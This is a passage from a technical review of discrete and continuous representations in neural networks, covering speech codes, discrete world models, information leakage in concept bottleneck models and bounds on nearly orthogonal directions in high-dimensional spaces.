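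With WavLM and 1,024 codes, softening lowered the word error rate on noisy recordings from 20.4% to 18.8%. Continuous vectors gave 16.0%, so softening closed just over a third of the gap. Softening didn't require retraining the recogniser, so it kept the efficiency of training on compact codes.

On English spoken by non-native speakers, softened codes did as well as or slightly better than continuous vectors. For WavLM, the error rate was 38.8% with 4,096 softened codes and 38.9% with continuous vectors. For HuBERT, the rates were 49.4% and 50.5%. Onda and colleagues suggest that codes suppress irrelevant acoustic details, which would help with unfamiliar pronunciation. But the margins are small, and the softened codes used a softmax temperature chosen for this kind of speech, while the continuous system had no such adjustment.

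Their voice conversion experiment gives clearer evidence that codes remove details about the speaker. They trained a synthesiser on one person's recordings, then gave it other people's speech to repeat in that person's voice. On a scale where 1 means an identical voice, the output's similarity to that voice averaged 0.818 with 1,024 ordinary codes and 0.727 with continuous vectors, which let through more of the original speaker's voice. But the codes also lost some of the words. An automatic transcriber got 7.58% of the words wrong with codes and 3.07% with continuous vectors.

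A codebook can also be trained for a particular task. In *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, codebook and recogniser together to recognise the speech of people with dysarthria, a condition that impairs control of the muscles used for speaking. They also penalised the system when an impaired speaker's mix of codes differed from that of a healthy speaker saying the same thing, so that the codes would leave out the severity of the impairment.

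| Input to the recogniser | Word error rate, UASpeech recordings | Word error rate, TORGO recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary k-means codes | 24.29% | 9.66% |
| Continuous vectors, encoder not tuned | 22.85% | 8.94% |
| Codes tuned with the recogniser | 22.07% | 7.88% |
| Continuous vectors tuned with the recogniser | 20.96% | 7.40% |

The paper's headline result is that tuned codes beat untuned continuous vectors. When the researchers also tuned the continuous vectors together with the recogniser, the vectors did better than the codes, even without the penalty for differences between speakers. Most of the codes' improvement came from the joint training, and the penalty added only 0.41 points on the first set of recordings and 0.17 on the second. The savings from using codes were also smaller than in the six-task comparison, with ordinary codes cutting training time by 48% on one set and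 16% on the other.

### When rounding removes noise

Rounding can make a code more reliable than the vector it came from. Suppose the correct value at every step of a calculation is a whole number, and each step adds an error of up to 0.3. Rounding after each step restores the exact value. Without rounding, the error could reach 6 after twenty steps.

Rounding to the nearest code works only if the correct values lie close to the codes. If the correct value is 2.45, an error of 0.1 moves it to 2.55. Rounding then gives 3, which makes the error more than five times as large. Argmax has the same problem near a boundary between two classes.

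Speech often behaves like the second case. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *StableToken* that common speech codes can change drastically with background noise so faint that the words remain perfectly intelligible. To prevent this, they process the sound in several parallel branches that vote on each bit of the code, so one branch near a boundary can't change the result alone. In the six-task comparison, a model trained only on audiobooks, with HuBERT as its encoder, got 20.35% of the words wrong in noisy recordings with codes and 10.81% with continuous vectors.

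### World models with discrete states

Agents that plan ahead may benefit more from rounding. A world model is a learned simulator of an agent's environment. Given an action and the latent state, a compact description of the current situation, it predicts the next latent state and the reward. The agent can practise on imagined sequences of events. Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so small errors can accumulate.

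Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, built DreamerV2, an agent that learned to play 55 Atari games inside such a simulator. The previous version of Dreamer had a random latent state made of continuous numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian (a bell curve). DreamerV2 replaced them with 32 variables that each pick one of 32 classes. Joined end to end, the one-hot vectors for these variables form a single vector of 1,024 entries with exactly 32 ones, often called multi-one-hot. It can take 32³² different values, so it can hold up to 160 bits.

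The version with discrete states scored higher than the Gaussian version on 42 games, lower on eight, and within 5% of it on five. Its median score was 1.64 times a professional player's, compared with 1.08 times for the Gaussian version.

The researchers said they did not know why and offered several hypotheses. One is that class probabilities can represent two separate outcomes. If a door leads to one of two rooms, the model can give each room a probability of one half, whereas a single Gaussian has to centre its prediction somewhere between the two, which may match neither room. Another is that having only 32 of 1,024 entries active helps the agent generalise. They also suggested that discrete variables suit abrupt changes in these games, such as an enemy disappearing, and may be easier to train.

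In both versions of the agent, the networks that choose actions also receive a continuous vector summarising what has happened so far, so the comparison is not between a fully discrete agent and a fully continuous one.

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, kept the discrete states. It used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. To see which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed stabilising techniques and training signals, but they did not try continuous states. DreamerV3's success therefore shows that discrete states can work in many settings, but not that they work better than continuous ones.

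### One-hot vectors against codebook vectors

The next network can receive a discrete code either as a one-hot vector or as the code's dense vector from the codebook. Both identify the same codebook entry, so comparing them separates the effect of using a discrete code from the effect of encoding it as a one-hot vector.

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison in small grid worlds, where an agent moves through rooms and may have to pick up a key to open a door. They first compared the one-hot codes of a VQ-VAE with continuous vectors from an ordinary autoencoder. They trained world models on a million recorded random moves, ran each for 30 steps, and checked how closely the simulated positions matched the real ones. Both kinds of model did equally well in an empty room. In a room with a gapped wall,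 agents simulated by the continuous model rarely got through the gap. The continuous model also had trouble predicting that the agent would pick up the key or go through the door, which random moves seldom achieve.

When the researchers made the world models larger, the difference disappeared. The continuous vectors contained enough information, but a small network had more difficulty learning from them.

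Meyer and colleagues then trained two world models on codes from a single VQ-VAE, one on the one-hot vectors and the other on the codebook vectors, with both inputs made the same size. The one-hot model was far more accurate, although the two inputs carried identical information and were equally discrete. The researchers therefore credit the improvement to the sparse, binary form of the one-hot vectors.

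Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, found the opposite with simulated robots. Their latent state has 512 pairs of numbers, and finite scalar quantisation rounds each pair to one of 15 codes. They gave the codes in different forms to the networks that predict rewards, estimate long-term value and choose actions. Agents learned as much per step of experience with one-hot vectors as with codebook vectors on every task they tried except making a humanoid walk, where codebook vectors did better. One-hot vectors also slowed the computation, because they need 7,680 entries instead of 1,024. When they used one-hot vectors in the network that predicts the next state, the agent failed to learn the task. Numbering the codes from 1 to 15 did not work there either, and in the other networks it was often worse than one-hot vectors.

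The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A robot's joint angles have a natural order, and in Scannell's codebook neighbouring codes stand for similar values. One-hot encoding removes that order by placing all codes the same distance apart. In the grid worlds, by contrast, some facts are yes-or-no, such as whether the agent has the key. The VQ-VAE also learned its codebook vectors to reconstruct pictures, so the distances between them may not help predict the agent's next move. With a one-hot input, the next layer can learn a new vector for each code. This fits the idea that a code should suit its task, but the experiments also differed in their networks and training, and neither team tried both kinds of task.

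The order of Scannell's codes is also useful when the agent plans. The agent averages all the codes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, instead of sampling one. The average is usually not a valid code, but it is a reasonable value in between because neighbouring codes have similar meanings.

Meyer and colleagues also tested agents that had to keep adapting as the layout of the rooms changed. In the world with a key, agents with one-hot codes earned an average total reward of 1,324 per layout, compared with 866 for agents with ordinary continuous vectors. Agents with sparse continuous inputs earned 1,033, so sparsity without full discreteness gave over a third of the benefit. In the world with a gap in the wall, it gave about two thirds. These figures exclude the initial period, when the one-hot codes took longer to learn.

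### Discrete states or a different training loss

Switching from continuous to discrete states usually changes the training loss too. A continuous world model typically learns by minimising the squared distance between the predicted and actual next state, while a discrete one can treat the next state as a class and learn with cross-entropy. If an agent does better with discrete states, the change in loss may therefore be the reason.

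Results are mixed on how much the loss matters. Scannell and colleagues found discrete states better than continuous ones even with squared error. Cross-entropy improved results further, but they traced this gain to drawing the next code at random during training, not to the loss itself. They also tried a continuous model with a mixture of Gaussians, which can represent two separate outcomes. The mixture sometimes helped on one set of robot tasks but did much worse on another, so the ability to represent several outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Meyer and colleagues found that their discrete world model was about equally accurate with either loss.

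*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes more importance to the loss. The experiments tested agents that learn from recorded data and must adapt to new tasks, in nine environments with six runs each. Rounding the latent state did not improve performance by itself, but predicting the next state as a class did.

A system can use a classification loss for a continuous quantity. DreamerV3 predicts rewards by spreading probability over a row of fixed values. If two neighbouring values are 2 and 3, the training target for a reward of 2.3 is 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The prediction is the average of the fixed values, weighted by their probabilities, so it can fall between them.

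### Recent moves back to continuous vectors

Some recent systems have gone back to continuous vectors because discrete tokens left out too much. *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026) describes a speech synthesiser whose developers had previously used discrete tokens. These tokens make it easier for a language model to predict the next piece of speech, but they limit the voice's acoustic detail and expression. The new system passes continuous vectors through a bottleneck that limits how much information they carry.

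*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports a similar result for video. The researchers trained world models on ordinary videos with no record of anyone's actions, so the models had to infer descriptions of the actions from the video. Continuous descriptions, again with a limit on how much information they could carry, captured the complexity of these actions. The usual codebooks, which round each description to an entry in a fixed list, did not.

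The Dreamer agents changed too when Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap gave Dreamer 4 continuous latent states in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). To limit accumulating errors, instead of rounding states to a codebook, they trained the world model to predict clean states from states with random noise added. When the model generates a long sequence, the program adds a little noise to the earlier states, so the model treats its own small errors as noise it has learned to ignore. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it by learning only from recorded play. Its success can't be credited to the continuous states alone, because its network and training method are also new, but it shows that a world model can run for a long time without a codebook.

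## Concept bottleneck models: hard labels, soft scores and hidden information

The codes in speech models and game-playing agents get their meanings from training, so a person can't easily tell what a given code stands for. In a concept bottleneck model, people name the intermediate values in advance. The first step predicts these concepts from the input, and the second predicts the answer from them alone.

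*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents two such models. One grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other identifies which of 200 species a bird in a photo belongs to from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has black wings. A radiologist who doubts a grade can see which concept values led to it. If the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can correct that value, and the second step recalculates the grade.

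The researchers simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Corrections also improved bird identification, although that test assumed the person never misjudges an attribute.

### What the second step receives

A hard concept is 0 or 1, while a soft concept is a probability, such as 0.83 for "has black wings", though some models pass on the logit instead. A concept embedding is a dense vector for a single concept. A full list of hard concepts is not one-hot, but some groups within it come close. For example, the bird data split wing colour into separate units for red, brown and so on, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains.

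The training method for the two steps also matters. In independent training, the second step learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of the trained first step. In joint training, both steps learn together, so errors in the answer also change how the first step scores the concepts. On birds, Koh and colleagues got 76.0% accuracy with independent training, 75.7% with sequential and 80.1% with joint, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. On x-rays, all three versions did about as well as an ordinary network or slightly better.

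### Information beyond the concept

Joint training may do better on birds because the scores come to hold more than the concepts they are named after. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define this leakage as the mutual information between the answer y and the soft concepts ĉ, given the hard concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

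H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains once the hard concepts are known. H(y | ĉ, c) is what remains once the soft scores are known too. The difference is the information the soft scores add about the answer.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, created datasets in which the concepts should be useless. In one, the points form four clusters stacked vertically. The concept is present in the upper two, and the answer alternates from one cluster to the next. The soft scores below are illustrative.

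| Cluster | Hard concept | Soft concept | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Upper middle | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Lower middle | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

If the clusters are equally common, the hard concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, the same as a fair coin toss. The soft score identifies the cluster and therefore the answer, so the leakage is 1 bit. The first step only had to learn to separate the upper clusters from the lower ones, but its score also reflects how far a point lies from the boundary.

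In the experiments, the second step classified each point by the three training points with the most similar concept scores:

| Dataset | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Four stacked clusters | 49.5% | 85.6% |
| Clusters in which the concepts are always absent | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| Odd or even digits, concepts always absent | 50.5% | 67.3% |

The digit test repeats an experiment by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data with every 4 and 5 removed. The true value of both concepts was always 0, but the model reached 69% accuracy using the soft scores. These scores still differed slightly from picture to picture, and the differences followed the main way the pictures vary. The training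 was sequential, so the first step did not reward the model for encoding whether a digit was odd or even. Soft targets in distillation also rely on small differences between low scores.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 stops this leakage but also discards well-founded doubt. In another of Lockhart's datasets, all the points with answer 0 lie where nobody could determine the concept, so doubt about the concept is evidence for that answer. Rounded scores gave 51.9% accuracy on this dataset. The researchers then ran the first step repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounded each result and passed on the average. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the four stacked clusters stayed at 49.7%. The formula doesn't separate leakage from well-founded doubt, because it counts any information in the scores about the answer beyond what the true concept provides.

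### Many hard concepts

A single hard concept holds at most one bit, but a hundred can describe a picture in some detail. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with meaningless concepts. They treated each picture of a 0, 1, 6 or 7 as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and cut that space with random planes. Each concept recorded only which side of one plane the picture was on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

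| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Together, the planes divide the space into many small regions, and pictures in the same region tend to look alike. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the second step uses concepts in a way a person would recognise.

The leakage formula doesn't detect this problem. If the first step predicts every hard concept correctly, ĉ equals c and the leakage is zero, even if the concepts are meaningless. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem with a fixed table of the concepts relevant to each class. A class's score is the sum of the predicted probabilities for its concepts, so irrelevant concepts can't contribute.

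Hard concepts do pass a different test, in which the concept labels are shuffled. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a hard model's accuracy was then at or near chance, while a model that uses continuous concept values without human labels was almost as accurate as before. The random planes gave a different result because they are meaningless but still depend on the picture, which shuffled labels do not.

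### The cost in accuracy

Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared hard and soft concepts on the bird photos, using 45 of the 112 attributes to simulate an incomplete list of concepts. They also predicted whether intensive-care patients would recover or die, using 18 concepts that describe how badly six organ systems were failing.

| Input to the second step | Bird species | Patient outcome |
|---|---|---|
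| Hard concepts | 56.1% | 82.7% |
| Soft concepts, sequential training | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| Soft concepts, joint training | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| No bottleneck | 84.4% | 92.7% |

On the bird data, the joint model beat the hard one by 16 points even though it was slightly worse at recognising the concepts, so the gain must come from other information in the scores. On the patient data, soft concepts recovered only about one of the ten points lost, so leakage can't be relied on to make up for a poor list of concepts.

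### Concept embeddings and corrections

A concept embedding has room for much more than a probability. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors from the picture for each concept, one for "present" (c⁺) and one for "absent" (c⁻). A small network estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and the second step receives a mixture:

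ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Suppose c⁺ is (1.2, 0.4), c⁻ is (−0.5, 0.8) and p is 0.1. The mixture is (−0.33, 0.76). If a person says the concept is present, the program sets p to 1 and passes on (1.2, 0.4). During training, the program makes such corrections at random, so the second step learns to respond to them.

These models matched or beat ordinary networks in accuracy, and they gained more from corrections than standard bottleneck models did. One likely reason is that a correction doesn't erase all the other information. Suppose two species both have black wings, and a soft model tells them apart because one usually scores 0.6 for that concept and the other 0.9. Correcting both scores to 1 removes the difference. In an embedding model, c⁺ comes from the picture, so it can still differ between the two species after the correction.

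The drawback is that a person who reads "black wings: 0.9" sees only p, while the second step receives a vector that may also contain information about the beak or the background.

Corrections can make a leaky model worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with little weight on concept accuracy, replacing its concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, revealing all the true concepts improved the hard model but sharply reduced the accuracy of the model without human labels. Independent training avoids much of this problem because the second step has learned from true concepts. In Koh's x-ray test, it gave the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, although it did slightly worse than the other methods before any corrections.

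### Whether to remove leakage

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is a fault, and much of the dispute depends on whether the concept list is complete. A list is complete if the picture contains no further information about the answer once the concepts are known.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that standard training doesn't create a bottleneck, because it rewards each unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for holding other information. In one test, models had to name the shape of a coloured object pictured in a room. The concepts were the object's colour and size, which give almost no information about its shape. Models that rounded the concepts to hard values got 29.7% right, little better than guessing among four shapes. The standard soft model got 100%, so the units labelled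 as colour and size must have carried information about shape.

Those units also held information that was not useful for the task. They reduced uncertainty about the viewing angle by 20.6% beyond what the concepts explained, compared with 40.9% for concept embeddings and 42.7% for an ordinary network.

To remove hidden information from the units, Almudévar and colleagues add noise to each one and pull its value towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, whatever else is in the picture. This removed all measurable information about the viewing angle. With a strong pull, accuracy on shape fell to 30.1%, which they regard as the correct result for such uninformative concepts. With a weak pull, accuracy stayed at 100%, so units can lose unrelated details and still leak information about shape.

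Leakage is harder to estimate outside such controlled tests. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. They estimate leakage by how much better the second classifier predicts the answer. On artificial data, the estimates mostly fell as the researchers reduced the leakage, but a few were negative, and an amount of information cannot be negative.

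The formula also cannot detect leakage when the concept list is complete. In the full bird data, every bird of a species has the same recorded attributes, and these identify the species. H(y | c) is therefore zero, and the formula gives zero leakage whatever the soft scores contain. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measures that can still detect leakage in this case. They measure how much more information each predicted concept carries about the answer, or about the other concepts, than its true label does.

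*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) assumes that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage can't be accurate, however well it is trained. The paper defines leakage as benign if it supplies what the list lacks and stays separate from the part that a correction changes. To encourage benign leakage, training also penalises wrong answers given after all the concepts have been corrected.

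With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, a model with 500 extra unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, while an independently trained model with little leakage reached 47.6%. The two models recognised the attributes about equally well, and the leaky model still improved when given corrections. Some other leaky models barely responded to corrections until Espinosa Zarlenga added the new penalty to their training.

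The paper also argues that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the other model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. But this comparison leaves out hundreds of smaller weights, and the 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that their combined effect is large. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its answers from an incomplete list of concepts. Such a list can't fully explain why an answer is correct, but a hard model's answer, right or wrong, always follows from the concepts it reports. Someone checking for a forbidden influence, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an x-ray, may therefore prefer the hard model despite its lower accuracy. The paper accepts that leakage can let such shortcuts through, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks.

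The two sides nearly agree on a design. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate unit for useful information outside the concept list, which resembles the 500 extra units in Espinosa Zarlenga's model. If the second step is a single linear layer, as in that model, a person can add up how much of each class's score came from named concepts and how much from the rest. That sum is misleading when the concept scores contain hidden extra information.

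## How many concepts a fixed number of dimensions can hold

The units of a concept bottleneck model can carry hidden information because even a short vector can hold far more than one concept per entry. The number of concepts it can hold depends on which vectors the code allows and how precisely the next stage can tell them apart.

### Counting patterns

A one-hot vector with N entries can name only N classes, so 1,000 entries hold about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000).

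If exactly k entries are 1 and the rest are 0, the number of patterns is the number of ways to choose k positions out of N:

C(N, k) = N! / (k! × (N − k)!)

If exactly two of 1,000 entries are 1 and the rest are 0, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible patterns. If any number of entries can be 1, each entry doubles the number of patterns, so N entries give 2ᴺ.

| Active entries out of 1,000 | Patterns | Bits |
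|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 (one-hot) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Exactly 2 | 499,500 | 19 |
| Exactly 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 78 |
| Any number | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹ | 1,000 |

The vectors in all four rows have 1,000 entries. The one-hot code holds so little only because it allows one active entry at a time.

The exponential advantage that Bengio and colleagues describe for distributed codes comes from the same count. Suppose a clustering algorithm has 20 centres and so distinguishes 20 regions of its input. If the 20 centres instead form ten separate clusterings with two centres each, every input gets ten yes-or-no answers, and the algorithm can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. All 1,024 are possible when the input has at least ten dimensions, but fewer are possible when it has less than ten. In two dimensions, for example, each clustering divides the plane with one straight line, and ten lines cut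 a plane into at most 56 regions.

Each pattern is a combination of features, though, not a separate feature. The code with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns has only 1,000 entries, so if each entry stands for one feature, it represents 1,000 features. To represent more features than it has dimensions, a network has to give them overlapping directions.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

In d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another. Many more may fit if the network can tolerate a little interference. Suppose two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1. When the first feature has the value 1 and the second is absent, the dot product with the second direction is 0.1 instead of 0. Let ε be the largest absolute cosine allowed between any two directions.

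A simple way to find such directions is to set each of a vector's d entries to +1/√d or −1/√d with equal chance. Every vector then has length 1. The cosine of two such vectors is the number of entries where they agree, minus the number where they disagree, divided by d. In four dimensions, (1, 1, −1, 1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 agree in three places and disagree in one, so their cosine is 0.5. In 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors agree in about 500 places, and their cosine is typically around 1/√1,000, or 0.03.

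Large cosines are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, gives

probability that one pair has a cosine of ε or more ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

A set of M vectors contains M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Multiplying the two gives a limit on the expected number of pairs that overlap too much:

expected number of bad pairs ≤ M(M − 1) exp(−dε²/2)

If the average number of bad pairs is below 1, at least one outcome of the coin tosses has no bad pairs, because otherwise the average would be 1 or more. The average is below 1 whenever M is at most exp(dε²/4), so at least that many directions fit.

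For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives e^2.5, or about 12 vectors. Each pair has at most a 1.35% chance of overlapping by more than ε. Twelve vectors form 66 pairs, so the expected number of such overlaps is at most 0.89. Thirteen form 78 pairs, which raises the limit to 1.05. The argument therefore guarantees far fewer vectors than the 1,000 coordinate axes, which are exactly orthogonal.

| Dimensions | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
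|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 6 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 12 | 22,000 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 12,288 | 2,200 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁵³ |

The guaranteed number of directions depends only on dε², so halving the permitted cosine requires four times as many dimensions to keep the same guarantee. At ε = 0.1, the guaranteed number exceeds the number of axes only from about 3,200 dimensions. This is because the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of 1/√d. In 1,000 dimensions, 0.1 is only about three times that size, and about one random pair in 600 exceeds it. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.2 is nearly thirteen times the typical size, and random pairs almost never reach it.

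*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the number of almost orthogonal vectors in n dimensions as exp(n). The growth is exponential, but this expression omits a factor of ε²/4 in the exponent, where ε is the largest cosine similarity allowed between any two vectors. For 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, including the factor reduces e^1000 to e^2.5, or about 12.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

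Researchers often justify the exponential growth with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions. For any M points in a space with any number of dimensions, if d is at least about 8 ln M / δ², some linear map takes the points into d dimensions and changes no squared distance between them by more than a fraction δ.

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) sets out how nearly orthogonal directions follow from this. Start with the axes of a very large space, which are exactly orthogonal, and include the origin so that the map also roughly preserves the length of each axis vector. Lengths and distances together determine dot products, because

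2 x·y = |x|² + |y|² − |x − y|²

After the map, the dot products are therefore still close to 0, and the cosines are at most 2δ/(1 − δ).

The lemma gives a much weaker guarantee than the coin-tossing argument. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) applies it to 768 dimensions with δ = 1/6 and gets a guarantee of only 13 directions, whose cosines can be as large as 0.4. With the same limit on cosines, the coin-tossing argument guarantees about 2 × 10¹³ directions. The lemma guarantees fewer because it has to preserve all the distances within any set of points, while the coin-tossing argument only has to keep cosines small.

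The lemma is close to the best possible for that harder task. *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) considers random maps that must preserve the length of any given vector except with probability p. For these maps, about 4 ln(1/p) / δ² dimensions are both sufficient and necessary as δ and p shrink.

### Better arrangements than chance

Careful placement fits many more directions than coin tosses do when ε is small. In 1,024 dimensions, for example, another 1,024 directions fit alongside the axes, for a total of 2,048. The construction starts with the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) and repeatedly doubles their length. Each doubling turns every pattern into two longer ones, the first made by repeating the pattern and the second by repeating it with the signs flipped in the second copy. After nine doublings there are 1,024 patterns, all orthogonal to one another. Dividing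 each pattern by 32 gives it length 1, so its cosine with every axis is 1/32 or −1/32, about 0.031 in absolute value.

Luisto also searched by computer, starting from random vectors and repeatedly moving them apart. In 1,024 dimensions, the search fitted 8,000 directions with no cosine above 0.071, a limit at which the coin-tossing argument guarantees only three directions. But when the search fitted 2,000 directions, the lowest it could get the largest cosine was 0.038. The hand-built set has 2,048 directions and a smaller largest cosine, so these searches don't find the maximum number of directions either.

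In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) ran similar searches with up to 32,000 vectors and fitted a formula to the results. For Llama 2 7B, a language model with 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 40 million directions at ε = 0.0645. This estimate extrapolates far beyond 32,000 vectors, and a simpler formula in the paper that also fits the searches well gives about 2 billion.

Guha's limit of 0.0645 is the average cosine between the model's own token embeddings plus two standard deviations. The lemma guarantees only about 8 directions at this limit, while the model has 32,000 tokens, and Guha concludes that training packs vectors much more tightly than chance. This doesn't follow, because the lemma requires every pair to stay within the limit, and many token pairs exceed it, such as "cat" and "Cat". In 4,096 dimensions, about 99.996% of random pairs have cosines within 0.0645 of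 zero, however many vectors there are.

Trained embeddings are often much less spread out than they could be. Luisto found an average cosine similarity of 0.44 between token embeddings in one version of the language model BERT and 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2.

### How small the largest overlap can be

The Welch bound gives a limit from the other side. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, derive it by adding up the squared cosines of all pairs. However someone arranges M directions in d dimensions, the average squared cosine is at least (M − d) / (d(M − 1)). The largest can't be below the average, so

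largest cosine ≥ √((M − d) / (d(M − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, this gives 0.5, which three directions at 120° to one another achieve exactly. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.030 or more.

The same inequality can limit the number of directions. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) states that at most d(1 − ε²) / (1 − dε²) directions fit in d dimensions if the allowed overlap ε is below 1/√d. With ε = 0.01, a network with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,111 directions, only about a tenth more than its number of dimensions.

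Once the allowed overlap ε reaches 1/√d, or about 0.032 in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound no longer limits the number of directions. For the special case where all pairs overlap equally and the directions are spread evenly, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) puts the limit at about d²/2, or about half a million directions for the same d.

For ε = 0.1, the largest number of directions known to fit is far below the smallest number known not to fit. An upper bound in Luisto's survey, based on how much of a sphere's surface each direction takes up, allows 2.5 × 10¹³⁴ directions in 768 dimensions. This bound must be far too high, because the same method allows 7 × 10¹¹⁶ exactly orthogonal directions, and the real maximum is 768.

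### Any number of classes in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough for a classifier with any number of classes, because the correct class only needs to have the highest logit and the class directions don't have to be nearly orthogonal.

M class weight vectors of length 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle. A hidden vector of length 1 that points the same way as one of them gives that class a logit of 1, its two neighbours a logit of cos(360°/M), and all other classes a lower one. Since this cosine is below 1, every class can have the highest logit.

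With 100 classes, the neighbours are 3.6° away and have logits of about 0.998, so the top class's logit is only 0.002 higher. After softmax, the top class is 0.2% more probable than either neighbour. Multiplying all the weight vectors by 1,200 would make it about ten times as probable as either neighbour, but it wouldn't move the boundaries between classes, so noise that shifts the hidden vector sideways by just over 0.03 would still push it across one.

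When the number of classes M is large, the winning logit leads its neighbours by about 2π²/M², so ten times as many classes make the lead a hundred times smaller. With 50,000 classes, the lead is about 8 × 10⁻⁹. Just below 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a computer that stores the logits in this format rounds the winning logit and its neighbours to the same value. The classes then tie, even though each could win in exact arithmetic.

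More dimensions give the classes more space. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on 100 classes with a ten-dimensional hidden vector. They measured how far each class's weight vector was from the nearest weighted average of the others. On the circle, this distance equals the winner's lead. With a low softmax temperature, training pushed the smallest of these distances towards the largest value possible for any arrangement.

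At most eleven points can all be the same distance apart in ten dimensions, so some of the 100 classes had to be closer together than others. The network tended to put similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. When the researchers imposed a different assignment of classes to positions, the model performed worse. A network with enough dimensions can end up with equally spaced classes, as in the neural collapse experiments. When there are too few dimensions for equal spacing, the distances between classes can reflect which ones are alike.

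### Precision and noise

With perfect precision, even one number could hold a whole book. Each letter could be written as two digits, from 01 for a to 26 for z, with all the digits placed after a decimal point. "Cat" becomes 0.030120, and a longer text only needs more digits. But an error of 0.000001 changes the last letter, so how much text the number can hold in practice depends on how accurately a program can store and read it.

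Shi and colleagues turn this into a count. Suppose each entry lies between −R and R, and the next stage can distinguish two values only if they differ by at least s. Each entry then has at most 1 + 2R/s usable values, which gives

number of distinguishable vectors ≤ (1 + 2R/s)ᵈ

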